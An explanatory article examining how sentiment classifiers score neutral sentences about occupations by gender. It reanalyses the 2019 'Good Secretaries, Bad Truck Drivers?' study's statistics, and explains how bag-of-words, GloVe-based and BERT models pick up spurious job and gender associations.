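# Gender stereotypes in how sentiment models rate occupations

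## What do a sentiment score and an occupational stereotype measure?

Sentiment analysis uses computer models to estimate whether a text expresses a positive or negative attitude. People mostly use these models, called sentiment classifiers, to sort opinions in shopping reviews, film criticism and posts about politicians. But the models return a score for any string of words, including sentences that state no opinion, such as "this woman is a nurse" and "this man is a truck driver". The scores for these two sentences can be far apart, and changing the job or the gender in either one can change its score. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019) used sentences of this form in *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?* to look for gender stereotypes about work. Whether a score can reveal a stereotype depends on what it measures and which scores one compares.

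### How a classifier arrives at a score

A developer starts with a collection of texts that people have already labelled positive or negative. The classifier converts each text into a list of numbers and combines these, using adjustable weights, into two totals, one for the label "positive" (z₊) and one for "negative" (z₋). A function called softmax turns the totals into probabilities that add up to 1, and the sentiment score is the one for "positive":

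score = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋))

Training changes the model's weights to make the correct labels more probable. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For a positive review, the loss is about 0.11 if the model's score is 0.9 and about 2.3 if the score is 0.1.

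A score of 0.8 estimates how likely a human labeller would have been to call the text positive, had it come from the same collection as the training examples. It does not measure the amount of praise, so a text that scores 0.8 is not necessarily twice as warm as one that scores 0.4. The estimate is much less reliable for a sentence from outside that collection, such as a statement about a nurse scored by a model trained on film reviews.

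Film reviews are a realistic case because so many classifiers were trained on them. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) used a parser to break 10,662 excerpts from Rotten Tomatoes reviews into 215,154 phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider that started at neutral, and most of the short phrases came out neutral. For a simpler task with only two labels, the researchers dropped the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the data. This version is now known as SST-2 and is part of *GLUE* (2018), a widely used set of language tests. The training set in general use has 67,349 items, including both phrases and whole sentences. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) reports that 55.8 per cent are positive and 44.2 per cent negative.

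A model trained on SST-2 cannot label a sentence "neutral". It computes only two totals, z₊ for "positive" and z₋ for "negative", and converts them into probabilities that must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. The training data also contained no neutral examples from which the model could have learned to favour neither label. A score of 0.5 means only that z₊ and z₋ are equal, and nothing in training pushes a factual sentence towards that score. A classifier that ignored its input would minimise cross-entropy on the training set by always giving a score of 0.558, the share of positive examples in that set.

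In practice, factual sentences can receive almost any score. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, a popular free classifier, warns that "This film was filmed in France" scores 0.89 and the same sentence about Afghanistan 0.08. *IndoBERT-Sentiment* (2026), which presents classifiers for Indonesian, recommends a two-label model when the user has already filtered the texts for opinion or needs only a positive-or-negative signal. Sentences about jobs don't meet the first condition because they are deliberately written to express no opinion.

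Adding a neutral label helps less than one might expect. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) had several language models classify Turkish shopping reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 70.1 per cent of the neutral reviews positive. The best model in the comparison, which had been trained on labelled reviews from the same dataset, correctly labelled only 61 per cent of the neutral ones. Karakaş and Şimşek argue that neutral is a category of its own that includes factual, mixed and weakly worded texts, rather than a midpoint between positive and negative.

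A scoring rule can also hide differences between jobs. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026), the rule returns exactly zero whenever neutral is the most probable label, and 91.85 per cent of 12,933 chatbot answers scored zero. Under that rule, a test of job sentences could produce mostly ties even if the underlying probabilities differed between jobs.

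### Tone, opinion and regard

The word "sentiment" has more than one meaning. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) separates the general polarity of an opinion (positive, neutral or negative) from sentiment towards a particular target. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, calls sentiment a confounded measure that mixes emotional tone with opinion. He had three language models label tweets about politicians separately for sentiment, emotional tone and the author's stance. The sentiment labels matched the tone labels much better than they matched the stance labels. Used as a measure of opinion, sentiment labels would be right about two-thirds of the time at most.

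"This woman is a nurse" has almost no emotional tone and takes no stance, but readers hold views about its subject. Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023), discussing how the same Hugging Face classifier scores sentences about food, objects that sentiment analysis is supposed to report the feeling the writer intended, not what the public thinks of the thing named. By that standard, a score near 1 for the nurse sentence is a mistake even if nearly everybody admires nurses.

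In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave the name "regard" to how favourably a text presents the person it describes, which is separate from the text's emotional tone. Their example is "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", where XYZ stands for a member of any group. The sentiment is positive because the friend is happy, but the regard for XYZ is negative.

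Human annotators rated about 300 machine-written sentences for both sentiment and regard. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.95 for sentences about how others saw a person ("XYZ was known for...") and 0.70 for sentences about a person's occupation. Sheng and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to the neutral wording of job descriptions, where the job itself conveys esteem or contempt and the adjectives do not. The occupations with low regard in their material were mostly illegal or sexually explicit, so 0.70 is at best a rough guide for jobs such as nurse and truck driver. The lower correlation is still enough reason not to treat a sentiment score as a measure of regard. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, accordingly measure the two separately, using another sentiment classifier with no neutral label.

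### Female share, gender typing, prestige and pay

To say that a score follows a stereotype, one has to compare the score with some fact about the job. At least four facts could be used, and discussions tend to conflate them.

Female share is the proportion of workers in an occupation who are women, and it comes from labour statistics. The number depends partly on how statisticians group occupations. Gadhia and colleagues, who use US figures for 2025, had to match "scientist" to the category "life, physical, and social science occupations".

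Gender typing is how strongly people or texts associate an occupation with women or with men, regardless of the share of women in it. *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms* (Garnham, Doehren and Gygax, 2015) compared gender typing with the real share of women. An earlier survey had asked 281 English speakers to estimate the proportion of women in 422 roles, and Garnham and colleagues found real figures for 290 of them, mostly from the British government. The estimates and the real figures had a correlation of 0.755, which rose to 0.849 for the 205 roles with trustworthy figures. People's estimates were therefore mostly right, but some were badly wrong. For example, respondents thought most barbers were men, whereas in the official figures most were women, a difference of more than 50 percentage points.

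Occupational prestige is the social standing that survey respondents give an occupation. Respondents also judge jobs on other dimensions, such as how warm or how powerful they seem. Prestige can differ from pay. A parish priest, for example, may have high standing and a small income.

An occupation's prestige, pay and gender stereotype are hard to separate. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi cite work by the psychologists Mary Ann Cejka and Alice Eagly, who found in 1999 that prestige and wages both correlate strongly with a masculine image of the occupation. A classifier whose scores rose only with pay would therefore also seem to prefer stereotypically male jobs across a typical list of occupations.

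### Splitting a score into job, gender and interaction

Gender is easier to isolate than any property of a job, because one can change it without changing the rest of the sentence. Two sentences that are identical except for one swapped word, such as "man" and "woman", form a counterfactual pair. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) define a fair classifier as one that keeps |f(x) − f(x′)| below some small tolerance, where f(x) is the score of a sentence and f(x′) is the score of its counterpart. They exempt pairs in which the swap changes what the sentence conveys. For example, a detector of abusive comments should not have to score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" equally, because only the first is a familiar insult. The pair "This woman is a nurse" and "This man is a nurse" needs no exemption, so a fair classifier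 should score the two sentences almost equally.

In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) built a large set of such sentences, including some without emotional words ("I saw this woman in the market"). They then subtracted the male score from the female score.

No similar method exists for jobs. Replacing "nurse" with "scientist" changes the pay, prestige, schooling, working hours and gender stereotype all at once.

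With a score for each gender g in each job j, one can write

score(g, j) = mean + job effect(j) + gender effect(g) + interaction(g, j)

The mean is the average score over all the sentences. The job effect is how far a job's average score over both genders is from that mean, and the gender effect is how far a gender's average score over all jobs is from it. The interaction is whatever remains. Here is an invented example.

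| | Nurse | Scientist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Man | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The female nurse's score is 0.75 − 0.15 − 0.05 + 0 = 0.55. Nurses score 0.30 below scientists, and women score 0.10 below men. The interaction is zero in every cell because the gap between women and men is the same in both jobs. The next example replaces the nurse with a flight attendant.

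| | Flight attendant | Scientist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Man | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

All the averages are the same as before, but women now score below men only as flight attendants. The female flight attendant's score is 0.75 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.50, where the last term is the interaction. If a researcher published only the averages, readers could not tell which table they came from. With more jobs, the average gap can be small enough to dismiss easily. If the gap is 0.20 in one job out of twenty and zero in the others, the average gap is 0.01.

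Whether an interaction appears also depends on the scale. The first table shows no interaction in probabilities, but the classifier computes with z₊ − z₋, and on that scale the gap between women and men is 0.42 for nurses and 1.21 for scientists. When probabilities are near 0 or 1, large differences in z₊ − z₋ become small differences in probability, so a study of very high or low scores should check for interactions on both scales.

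Garnham and colleagues describe stereotyping as applying beliefs about a social category to its members. Of the three findings, "nurses score below scientists" is not by itself evidence of a gender stereotype, because it does not compare women with men, and a classifier that could not tell "man" from "woman" might produce it. Differences between jobs become evidence about gender only if, across many jobs, scores fall as jobs become more female-typed while pay, prestige and other factors stay level. Even then, the pattern would concern work associated with women, whoever does it.

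A model that scores women below men has a gender bias, possibly a harmful one. But if the gap is the same for every occupation, it is not an occupational stereotype, because it does not link either gender to particular jobs.

That leaves the interaction, the only term that depends on the match between person and job, but it is only a possible measure of stereotyping. The ordinary stereotype predicts lower scores for women as truck drivers and for men as nurses. A lower score for women as flight attendants would be the opposite pattern, since 72 per cent of flight attendants were women in the US figures that Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi used. One could still call it a stereotype by supposing that the classifier penalises women in "women's jobs", but an account that fits either direction after the fact explains neither. A proper test would fix the direction beforehand and then check, across many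 jobs, whether the gap between women's and men's scores follows the gender each job is associated with. The share of women in a job is a tolerable substitute for that association in most occupations, but for barbers it would predict the opposite of what the stereotype predicts.

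## What did the first test of job sentences find?

Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi presented their test in August 2019 at the First Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing, in Florence. A year earlier, Kiritchenko and Mohammad had compared pairs of sentences that differed only in the person's gender, and many of these sentences contained emotional words. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi also used such pairs, but they left out the emotional words and put a job in every sentence.

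### Eight hundred sentences and three classifiers

Each sentence has the form "noun is a/an profession". Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi combined 20 pairs of noun phrases, such as "This boy" and "This girl", with 20 jobs, which makes 400 counterfactual pairs or 800 sentences. Some sentences are odd because they give a boy an adult's job, such as lawyer. The two sentences in a pair may not be equally odd, because English speakers call grown women "girls" more readily than they call grown men "boys".

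They chose the jobs to cover a wide range of female shares, using US labour figures for 2018 and earlier research on occupational stereotypes.

| Workforce | Jobs |
|---|---|
| More than 70 per cent men | truck driver, mechanic, pilot, chef, soldier |
| 60 to 65 per cent men | scientist, lawyer, doctor |
| Roughly even | tailor, gym trainer |
| Female share rising over time | baker, bartender |
| 60 to 65 per cent women | writer, dancer |
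| More than 70 per cent women | teacher, flight attendant, clerk, secretary, nurse |
| No clear figure | professor |

Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi trained all three classifiers on SST-2, the film-review data, which has only two labels, so none of the models could rate a sentence as neutral. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, ignores word order, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Words that weren't in the training data add nothing. The second, a BiLSTM, is a neural network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. It starts from GloVe, a ready-made set of word representations in which words with similar uses have similar numbers. The third, BERT, is a larger network that had already been trained on a large amount of general text. On review sentences held back from training, the three models were right 82.7, 84.1 and 93.0 per cent of the time.

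For each model, Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi subtracted the male score from the female score in every pair and ran a paired t-test. This test divides the average difference by its standard error, an estimate of how much the average would vary from one sample of pairs to another. The result gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero. They set the significance threshold at 0.01 and applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With three models, a difference was significant only if its p-value was below 0.0033.

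### Gender gaps in opposite directions

All three models passed the test, but they did not agree on which gender scored higher.

| Model | Female minus male | Highest-scoring jobs | Lowest-scoring jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | +0.035 | secretary, teacher, writer | truck driver, flight attendant, then a tie |
| BiLSTM | +0.077 | dancer, secretary, scientist | truck driver, gym trainer, nurse |
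| BERT | −0.040 | scientist, chef, dancer | truck driver, clerk, tailor |

Two of the three models gave women a higher average score than men, while BERT scored men higher. The largest gap favoured women. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi trace the gaps favouring women to film reviews that were slightly more positive when they mentioned women, and suspect that BERT's gap came from its earlier training on general text. The results don't support a general claim that sentiment classifiers favour men.

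The bag-of-words model could not have learned an occupational stereotype, even from film reviews full of them. It adds a weight for "woman" to a weight for "nurse" and cannot give the combination its own weight. On the scale of z₊ − z₋, its gap between women and men is the same for every job, apart from small adjustments for sentence length and rare words. Only the BiLSTM and BERT could therefore show an interaction between gender and job, and Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi looked for one only in BERT.

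### Scientists at the top, truck drivers at the bottom

Scores differed much more between jobs than between women and men. BERT's average score was 0.99 for scientists and 0.34 for truck drivers, a difference about 16 times its gender gap. Gadhia and colleagues similarly found that, in stories written by a language model in 2026, the spread in regard between occupations was about ten times the gap between women and men.

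The order of the jobs does not follow gender in any obvious way. Of the nine places in the three lists of high scorers, six went to jobs with a majority of women and three to jobs with a majority of men. Truck driver, one of the most male jobs in the set, came last in every model. The low scorers also included flight attendants, nurses and clerks, who are mostly women, and tailors and gym trainers, whose workforces are about evenly split. At least one job, secretary, scored high by accident, because reviewers liked the 2002 film *Secretary* and this raised the job's score in the two simpler models.

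Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi thought BERT's ranking reflected stereotypes about white-collar and blue-collar work, and noted that its scores tended to rise with pay. Social class fits the two extremes of the ranking better than gender does. It fits the rest less well, because clerks, who do office work, scored near the bottom and chefs scored near the top.

Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi did not correlate the scores with female share across all the jobs, which would have been a direct check. Even that check could easily have missed a moderate tendency for jobs with more women to score lower. Leaving out professors, who have no clear figure for female share, it would have covered 19 jobs, and a correlation across that many must reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

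### Female pilots and male flight attendants

Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi looked for stereotypes about particular jobs by calculating the gap between BERT's scores for women and men in each job. The gap was most positive for pilots, meaning that female pilots outscored male pilots by more than women outscored men in any other job, though the researchers did not publish the figure. The gap was most negative for flight attendants, followed by bartenders and clerks.

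To check whether these gaps merely reflected a general gender bias in BERT, they ran a control that replaced the job with "person", as in "This woman is a person". Across the 20 resulting pairs, sentences about women scored 0.039 higher than those about men.

| Job | Women in the job | Female minus male | Difference from "person" | Difference from the average job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight attendant | 72% | −0.132 | −0.171 | −0.092 |
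| Bartender | 55% | −0.126 | −0.165 | −0.086 |
| Clerk | 86% | −0.116 | −0.155 | −0.076 |

The last two columns follow from the published figures. For flight attendants, −0.132 − 0.039 = −0.171, so replacing "person" with "flight attendant" lowers women's scores relative to men's by 0.171. Compared with the average job, whose gap is −0.040, the difference is smaller, at −0.092. Half of this is the interaction term, which is −0.046 for female flight attendants and +0.046 for male flight attendants.

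The choice of comparison matters because the average job is 0.079 below the control. BERT may give women relatively lower scores whenever a sentence mentions a job, or "person" may just happen to have a gap that favours women, as "pilot" does. These explanations can't be distinguished with only one control word. A dozen neutral words, such as "neighbour" and "visitor", would have made a better baseline.

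The direction of the gaps is more surprising than their size, because it reverses the ordinary stereotype. Female pilots outscored male pilots, and male flight attendants outscored female ones. Male clerks also outscored female clerks, although most clerks are women. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi noted the contrast between a men's job at one end and a women's job at the other, but did not mention the reversal.

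These results are not enough to show that BERT penalises women for doing "women's work". That conclusion would need support from the other women's jobs, and Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi gave no gaps for nurses, secretaries or teachers. The contrast between the two ends of the list is also fairly weak evidence. Five of the 20 jobs are strongly male and five are strongly female, so a random ordering would put one of each kind in the two end places 13 per cent of the time.

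The probability scale also hides some gaps. Scientists average 0.99, so even allowing for rounding, the gap between female and male scientists cannot be more than 0.03, however wide it is in z₊ − z₋. The list of jobs with the widest gaps therefore depends partly on how close each job's average is to 0 or 1.

### Spinsters and bachelors

Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi also compared the 20 noun pairs with each other. The widest gap in BERT's scores was between "spinster" and "bachelor", at −0.404. They attribute it to semantic pejoration, in which the female form of a word gradually picks up a bad meaning, since a spinster is supposedly lonely and old while a bachelor is young and carefree.

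BERT may well have learned a sexist usage here, but "bachelor" and "spinster" are a poor test of how it rates women at work. "Spinster" is often an insult, so the swap changes more than the person's gender. Garg and colleagues' definition of fairness exempts swaps that change what a sentence conveys, and this one arguably qualifies.

The pair has a large influence on the main result. Every noun pair appears with every job, so each contributes one-twentieth of the average. The contribution of "spinster" and "bachelor" is −0.404 / 20 = −0.020, which is half of BERT's overall gap of −0.040. Without them, the average of the other 19 pairs is

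(20 × −0.040 + 0.404) / 19 ≈ −0.021

Men still score higher than women, but by half as much.

The gap for flight attendants is harder to attribute to a single noun pair. The largest difference one pair could contribute is −1, if BERT gave the female sentence 0 and the male sentence 1. Even if "spinster" and "bachelor" did this, the other 19 pairs would still have an average gap of (20 × −0.132 + 1) / 19 ≈ −0.086. But a few pairs together could explain the result, since the 20 differences add up to −2.64 and three pairs with very large gaps could produce that total.

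### Four hundred pairs or twenty?

A trained classifier always gives the same sentence the same score, so these results contain no measurement noise. The uncertainty is about whether the gap would persist with other sentences. The t-test addresses this by treating the 400 pairs as a random sample of independent observations. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi acknowledge that the pairs are not independent, but they did not correct for this. If BERT gives "spinster" a low score, it will probably do so for most of the 20 jobs, and the test then counts the same fact about that word up to 20 times.

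The same problem occurs in tests of what language models can do. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity of scores within a group of related questions. Each group counts as one observation if its scores are perfectly correlated, and the correction changes nothing if they are uncorrelated. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the uncorrected one.

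For BERT, the published figures are enough to work out how strong the evidence could be if the 20 noun pairs were the sample. The standard error depends on how much the 20 gaps differ from one another. One gap is −0.404 and the average is −0.040. The spread is smallest, and the evidence strongest, if the other 19 gaps are all identical. In that case

standard error = |−0.404 − (−0.040)| / 19 ≈ 0.019

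t = −0.040 / 0.019 ≈ −2.1

With 20 pairs, a t of this size gives a p-value of about 0.05, far above the threshold of 0.0033 that Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi set. Any variation among the other 19 pairs would raise the p-value further. Treating the same figures as 400 independent pairs could give a t as low as −9.6, which would look like overwhelming evidence.

Mitterer (2022), in *A “names-as-fixed-effect fallacy” in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, describes a close parallel. Researchers had emailed more than 250,000 Americans using only ten names, each suggesting a Black or a White sender. People answered the Black names less often, with a p-value below 0.0001. When Mitterer reanalysed the data, treating the names as a sample from a larger set, the p-value rose to 0.087 for the general public and 0.155 for elected officials. Reply rates varied among names of the same implied race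 by about as much as they differed between the two groups, so a different choice of names could have changed the result. The researchers needed more names to fix this, as sending more emails would have done little.

BERT could still have a gender gap. A single extreme value can make a t-test unreliable, and "spinster" inflates the standard error as well as the average. If men had scored higher in all 19 other pairs, even slightly, that would be good evidence of a real preference, but Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi did not publish the gaps for those pairs. They also did not publish gaps by noun for the bag-of-words model or the BiLSTM, the two models in which women scored higher, so the same calculation cannot be done for them.

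A better analysis would allow for variation among the jobs as well as the nouns. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, use a mixed-effects model, which estimates an overall effect while allowing individual words and sentence patterns to differ from the average. A version for the 2019 test could be

d(n, j) = a + b × F(j) + u(n) + v(j) + e(n, j)

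Here d(n, j) is the female score minus the male score for noun pair n in job j, and F(j) is the job's female share minus the average share. The constant a is the overall gender gap, u(n) and v(j) let the gap vary between noun pairs and between jobs, and e(n, j) is what remains. The number b measures how the gap changes with female share. It would be positive if people scored higher in jobs that fit their gender, and negative if the pattern for pilots and flight attendants held across all the jobs. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi did not formally test the interaction, and the three gaps they published are too few to estimate b.

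Treating words as a sample does not always weaken a finding. Shrestha and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study of how strongly BERT associates professions with male or female words. For male-dominated professions, the difference in association barely changed, from 0.99 to 1.00 on a logarithmic scale, and gender explained half the variation in the scores. In a second study of 104 gender-neutral nouns, such as "chef" and "customer", the difference was again close to the original, but gender explained only 6 per cent of the variation. Both studies measured associations between words, not sentiment, so they suggest that BERT does associate jobs with gender but leave open whether this affects the sentiment scores.

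### One wording and one version of each model

All 800 sentences have the same form. To test how much wording matters, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took seven sentence patterns from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's set and reworded them in 40 ways that kept roughly the same meaning, for example by changing the tense or using a synonym. They scored the sentences with a classifier built on RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. In 13 of the 40 cases, the rewording changed the finding on gender bias. Nine went from favouring men to showing no significant difference, three went the other way, and one switched from favouring men to favouring women. Those sentences contained emotional words. A plain statement about a job gives a classifier less evidence of sentiment, so its score may be at least as sensitive to wording. The job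 test could easily have included other wordings, such as "She works as a nurse" and "The nurse is a woman."

The results may also depend on the particular copy of BERT. Training a network begins with random numbers, and different starting numbers produce models that are about equally accurate but differ in other ways. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, examined five versions of BERT that differed only in this random start. For each of 923 professions, they measured how much more probable "he" was than "she" at the start of a sentence such as "... is a nurse". The scores for individual professions had a correlation of only about 0.60 between versions.

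Such differences can persist after further training. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports a test in which models built on different versions of BERT had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. A measure of their gender bias averaged 0.45 and varied between versions by about 0.11, roughly twice the variation expected if the starting version made no difference. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) recommends treating such results as "statements about individual model checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). On that view, −0.132 for flight attendants describes the copy of BERT that Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi trained, and another copy might have put a different job at the bottom.

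Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi released both their sentences and their code, so repeating the test with several training runs would take little work. No one appears to have published a direct replication.

The most similar later test of the gender effect is in *Gender Bias in BERT* (Jentzsch and Turan, 2023). They trained 63 film-review classifiers from seven models in the BERT family, then made a male and a female version of each of 25,000 real reviews by replacing words such as "he" and "actress". The scores of the two versions differed by a statistically significant amount in 57 classifiers, of which 41 scored the male versions higher and 16 the female ones. That agrees with the direction of BERT's gap in 2019, but the gaps were much smaller. The largest average gap in any classifier was 0.014, about a third of the 0.040 that Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi found, and most were below 0.005. The smaller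 gaps are not surprising, since a film review contains plenty of opinion to determine its score, whereas "This man is a clerk" contains none.

Jentzsch and Turan also found that the choice of gendered words could reverse the result. They used three word lists to measure the bias of a classifier built on the larger version of BERT. When they swapped only pronouns, or a short list of mainly family words, the classifier gave slightly higher scores to the female reviews. When they swapped all 341 word pairs on their longest list, it gave higher scores to the male reviews. They didn't test occupations, so their results don't apply to the gaps for pilots and flight attendants.

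## Why does a classifier give a neutral sentence about a job a good or bad score?

Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi trained all three of their classifiers on the same film reviews, but the classifiers differed in how they ranked the jobs and which gender they scored higher. This is partly because the BiLSTM and BERT also drew on general text, while the bag-of-words model used only the reviews.

### Adding up word weights

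A bag-of-words classifier with logistic regression computes

p = sigmoid(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here p is the sentiment score. Each word has a weight w and a value x, which in the simplest version is 1 if the word is in the sentence and 0 otherwise. The constant b is the same for every sentence. The sum in brackets is z₊ − z₋, and with only two labels, sigmoid gives the same result as softmax.

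As an invented example, suppose that b is 0.1, "woman" has a weight of +0.2, "secretary" has a weight of +0.9, "truck" and "driver" have weights that add up to −0.5, and every other word has a weight of zero.

| Sentence | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| This woman is a secretary | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 0.77 |
| This woman is a truck driver | 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.45 |
| This woman is a (job never seen in training) | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.57 |

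If a job never came up in training, its score comes entirely from the rest of the sentence. Several jobs in the 2019 test did not occur in SST-2, and these tied near the bottom of the bag-of-words ranking. They ranked low because most of the jobs that reviewers did mention had pushed the score up, not because the model had learned anything negative about them.

The weights come from training. After each example, the model changes the weight of every word by

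Δw = η(y − p)x

where y is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and η is a small step size. A word gains weight when it occurs in a positive text and loses weight when it occurs in a negative one, and the change is larger if the model's score was far off. It makes no difference whether the word had anything to do with the reviewer's opinion. The weights settle when these changes cancel out for each word. At that point the average score of the training texts that contain "woman" equals the share of those texts that are positive. (In practice, developers usually add a penalty for large weights, which holds back the weights of rare words most.)

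### The film *Secretary*

The two simpler models gave secretaries high scores because of favourable reviews of the 2002 film *Secretary* in their training data. Hugging Face's copy of the SST-2 training data includes "secretary is a genial romance that maintains a surprisingly buoyant tone throughout", with a positive label. The text is all in lower case, so the bag-of-words model has one weight for both the film and the job. SST-2 includes phrases as well as whole sentences, so one review can supply several positive examples of the same word.

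Actors' names cause the same problem. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) describes a bag-of-words classifier trained on film reviews that gave "seagal", after the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, a weight larger in magnitude than the one for "failure". The paper defines the link between a word and a label as genuine only if one would expect the word to help determine the label, all else being equal. By this definition, the link between "secretary" and a sentiment label is not genuine, and the same would be true of most job names.

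In a film review, a job usually belongs to a character. If a critic pans a drama about a truck driver, the review is labeled negative because the film is bad, and the classifier lowers its weights for "truck" and "driver". Those weights depend on the quality of the films that happened to feature truck drivers. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi explained only the score for secretaries, so the low scores for truck drivers and flight attendants in this model could be accidents of the same kind.

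Researchers could plant job names in training reviews to test how easily a classifier accidentally learns to score a job as good or bad. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) uses a similar design with actors. It puts one actor's name into a small number of positive training reviews and another's into negative ones. Each of about 10,000 test reviews then appears in three versions, one with the original actor and one with each planted actor. Repeating the experiment with "nurse" and "mechanic" would show how many reviews it takes to shift a job's score.

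### Why the simpler models scored women higher

SST-2 has 1,182 sentences with a male noun and 601 with a female noun. Each sentence is labeled 0 (negative) or 1 (positive), and the average label is 0.535 for the male group and 0.599 for the female group. This means that about 632 sentences in the male group and 360 in the female group are positive. If the female group had the same share of positive sentences as the male group, it would have about 322, so the gender difference in the training data is about 38 sentences.

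The difference of 0.064 is small, but it is probably not just chance. If the sentences were independent, it would be about 2.6 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.01. The evidence is weaker if many of the sentences come from reviews of the same few films.

The bag-of-words model's gap of 0.035 was about half the gap in the data. This makes sense because a positive sentence about a woman also contains words such as "moving" or "funny", and the model attributes part of the positive label to those words. The BiLSTM's gap was 0.077, slightly larger than the gap in the data. The labels record opinions of films, and a critic can praise a film about a woman without liking her, so neither gap means that reviewers thought better of women than of men.

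### How word vectors pass sentiment from one word to another

GloVe represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers computed from how often words occur near each other in a very large body of text. A simple classifier built on these vectors has one weight for each position in the list. A word with vector v contributes w·v to the score, where w is the list of weights. To compute w·v, the classifier multiplies each number in v by the weight in the same position and adds up the results.

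This changes what the model learns from each example. If it trains on a word t, the weights change by η(y − p) times the vector of t. For any other word u, the contribution to z₊ − z₋ then changes by

η(y − p) × v(t)·v(u)

In a bag-of-words model, each word has its own position in the list, so v(t)·v(u) is zero for two different words, and training on one doesn't change the other's score. With word vectors, the product is usually not zero. Suppose a positive example contains "gentle", with η = 1 and y − p = 0.5. If v(gentle)·v(nurse) is 0.6 and v(gentle)·v(mechanic) is 0.1, the score for "nurse" rises by 0.30 and the score for "mechanic" by 0.05, although the example contains neither word. The BiLSTM puts the vectors through a more complicated network, but it also tends to treat words with similar vectors alike.

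Robyn Speer demonstrated the effect in the 2017 ConceptNet tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. She trained a classifier on GloVe vectors, using a list of words that people had marked as positive or negative. It correctly classified 95 per cent of the words she had held back. She then scored sentences by averaging the results for their words, on the scale of z₊ − z₋. "Let's go get Italian food" got 2.04 and the same sentence about Mexican food got 0.39, equivalent to scores of about 0.89 and 0.60. "My name is Emily" got 2.23, while "My name is Shaniqua" got −0.47. The word list contained no opinions about people called Emily or Shaniqua, so the difference had to come from the vectors.

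The size of the effect depends heavily on which word vectors the classifier uses. Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, trained the same kind of classifier on three sets of vectors and compared its scores for nationalities. Their measure is zero if every nationality is equally likely to count as negative. It was 0.62 for GloVe, 0.19 for word2vec, which Google trained on news, and 0.01 for ConceptNet's vectors, which come from a mixture of curated sources. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi used GloVe, which gave the most uneven scores of the three.

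A job's subject matter can also affect its score. Nurses were among the BiLSTM's three lowest-scoring jobs, but Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi did not investigate why. It may be because "nurse" often occurs near words for illness, pain and death, which are negative in most contexts. If so, the low score would reflect nurses' work with sick people rather than a low opinion of nurses.

### What BERT brings from general text

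BERT first learned from general text by guessing hidden words, a stage called pretraining. Knowing which jobs involve planes helps fill the gap in "The ... landed the plane". Other sentences contain information about which jobs appear with "he" or "she", and which appear with praise or complaint. Further training on SST-2 then adjusted what BERT had learned.

BERT also represents a word differently in different sentences, so it can distinguish the film *Secretary* from a woman who is a secretary. Secretary was not among its three highest-scoring jobs. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi suggest that extensive pretraining may remove peculiarities of a small training set.

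They also called pretraining a "possible reason" why BERT scored men higher, but they left this for future work, so it remains a guess. Learning from general text does not always pull scores towards men, because the BiLSTM used GloVe vectors, which also come from an enormous amount of general text, and it favoured women even more than the bag-of-words model did. If pretraining was responsible, the cause must be something more specific, such as the particular texts that BERT learned from or what it learned about "spinster", which accounts for half of its gap.

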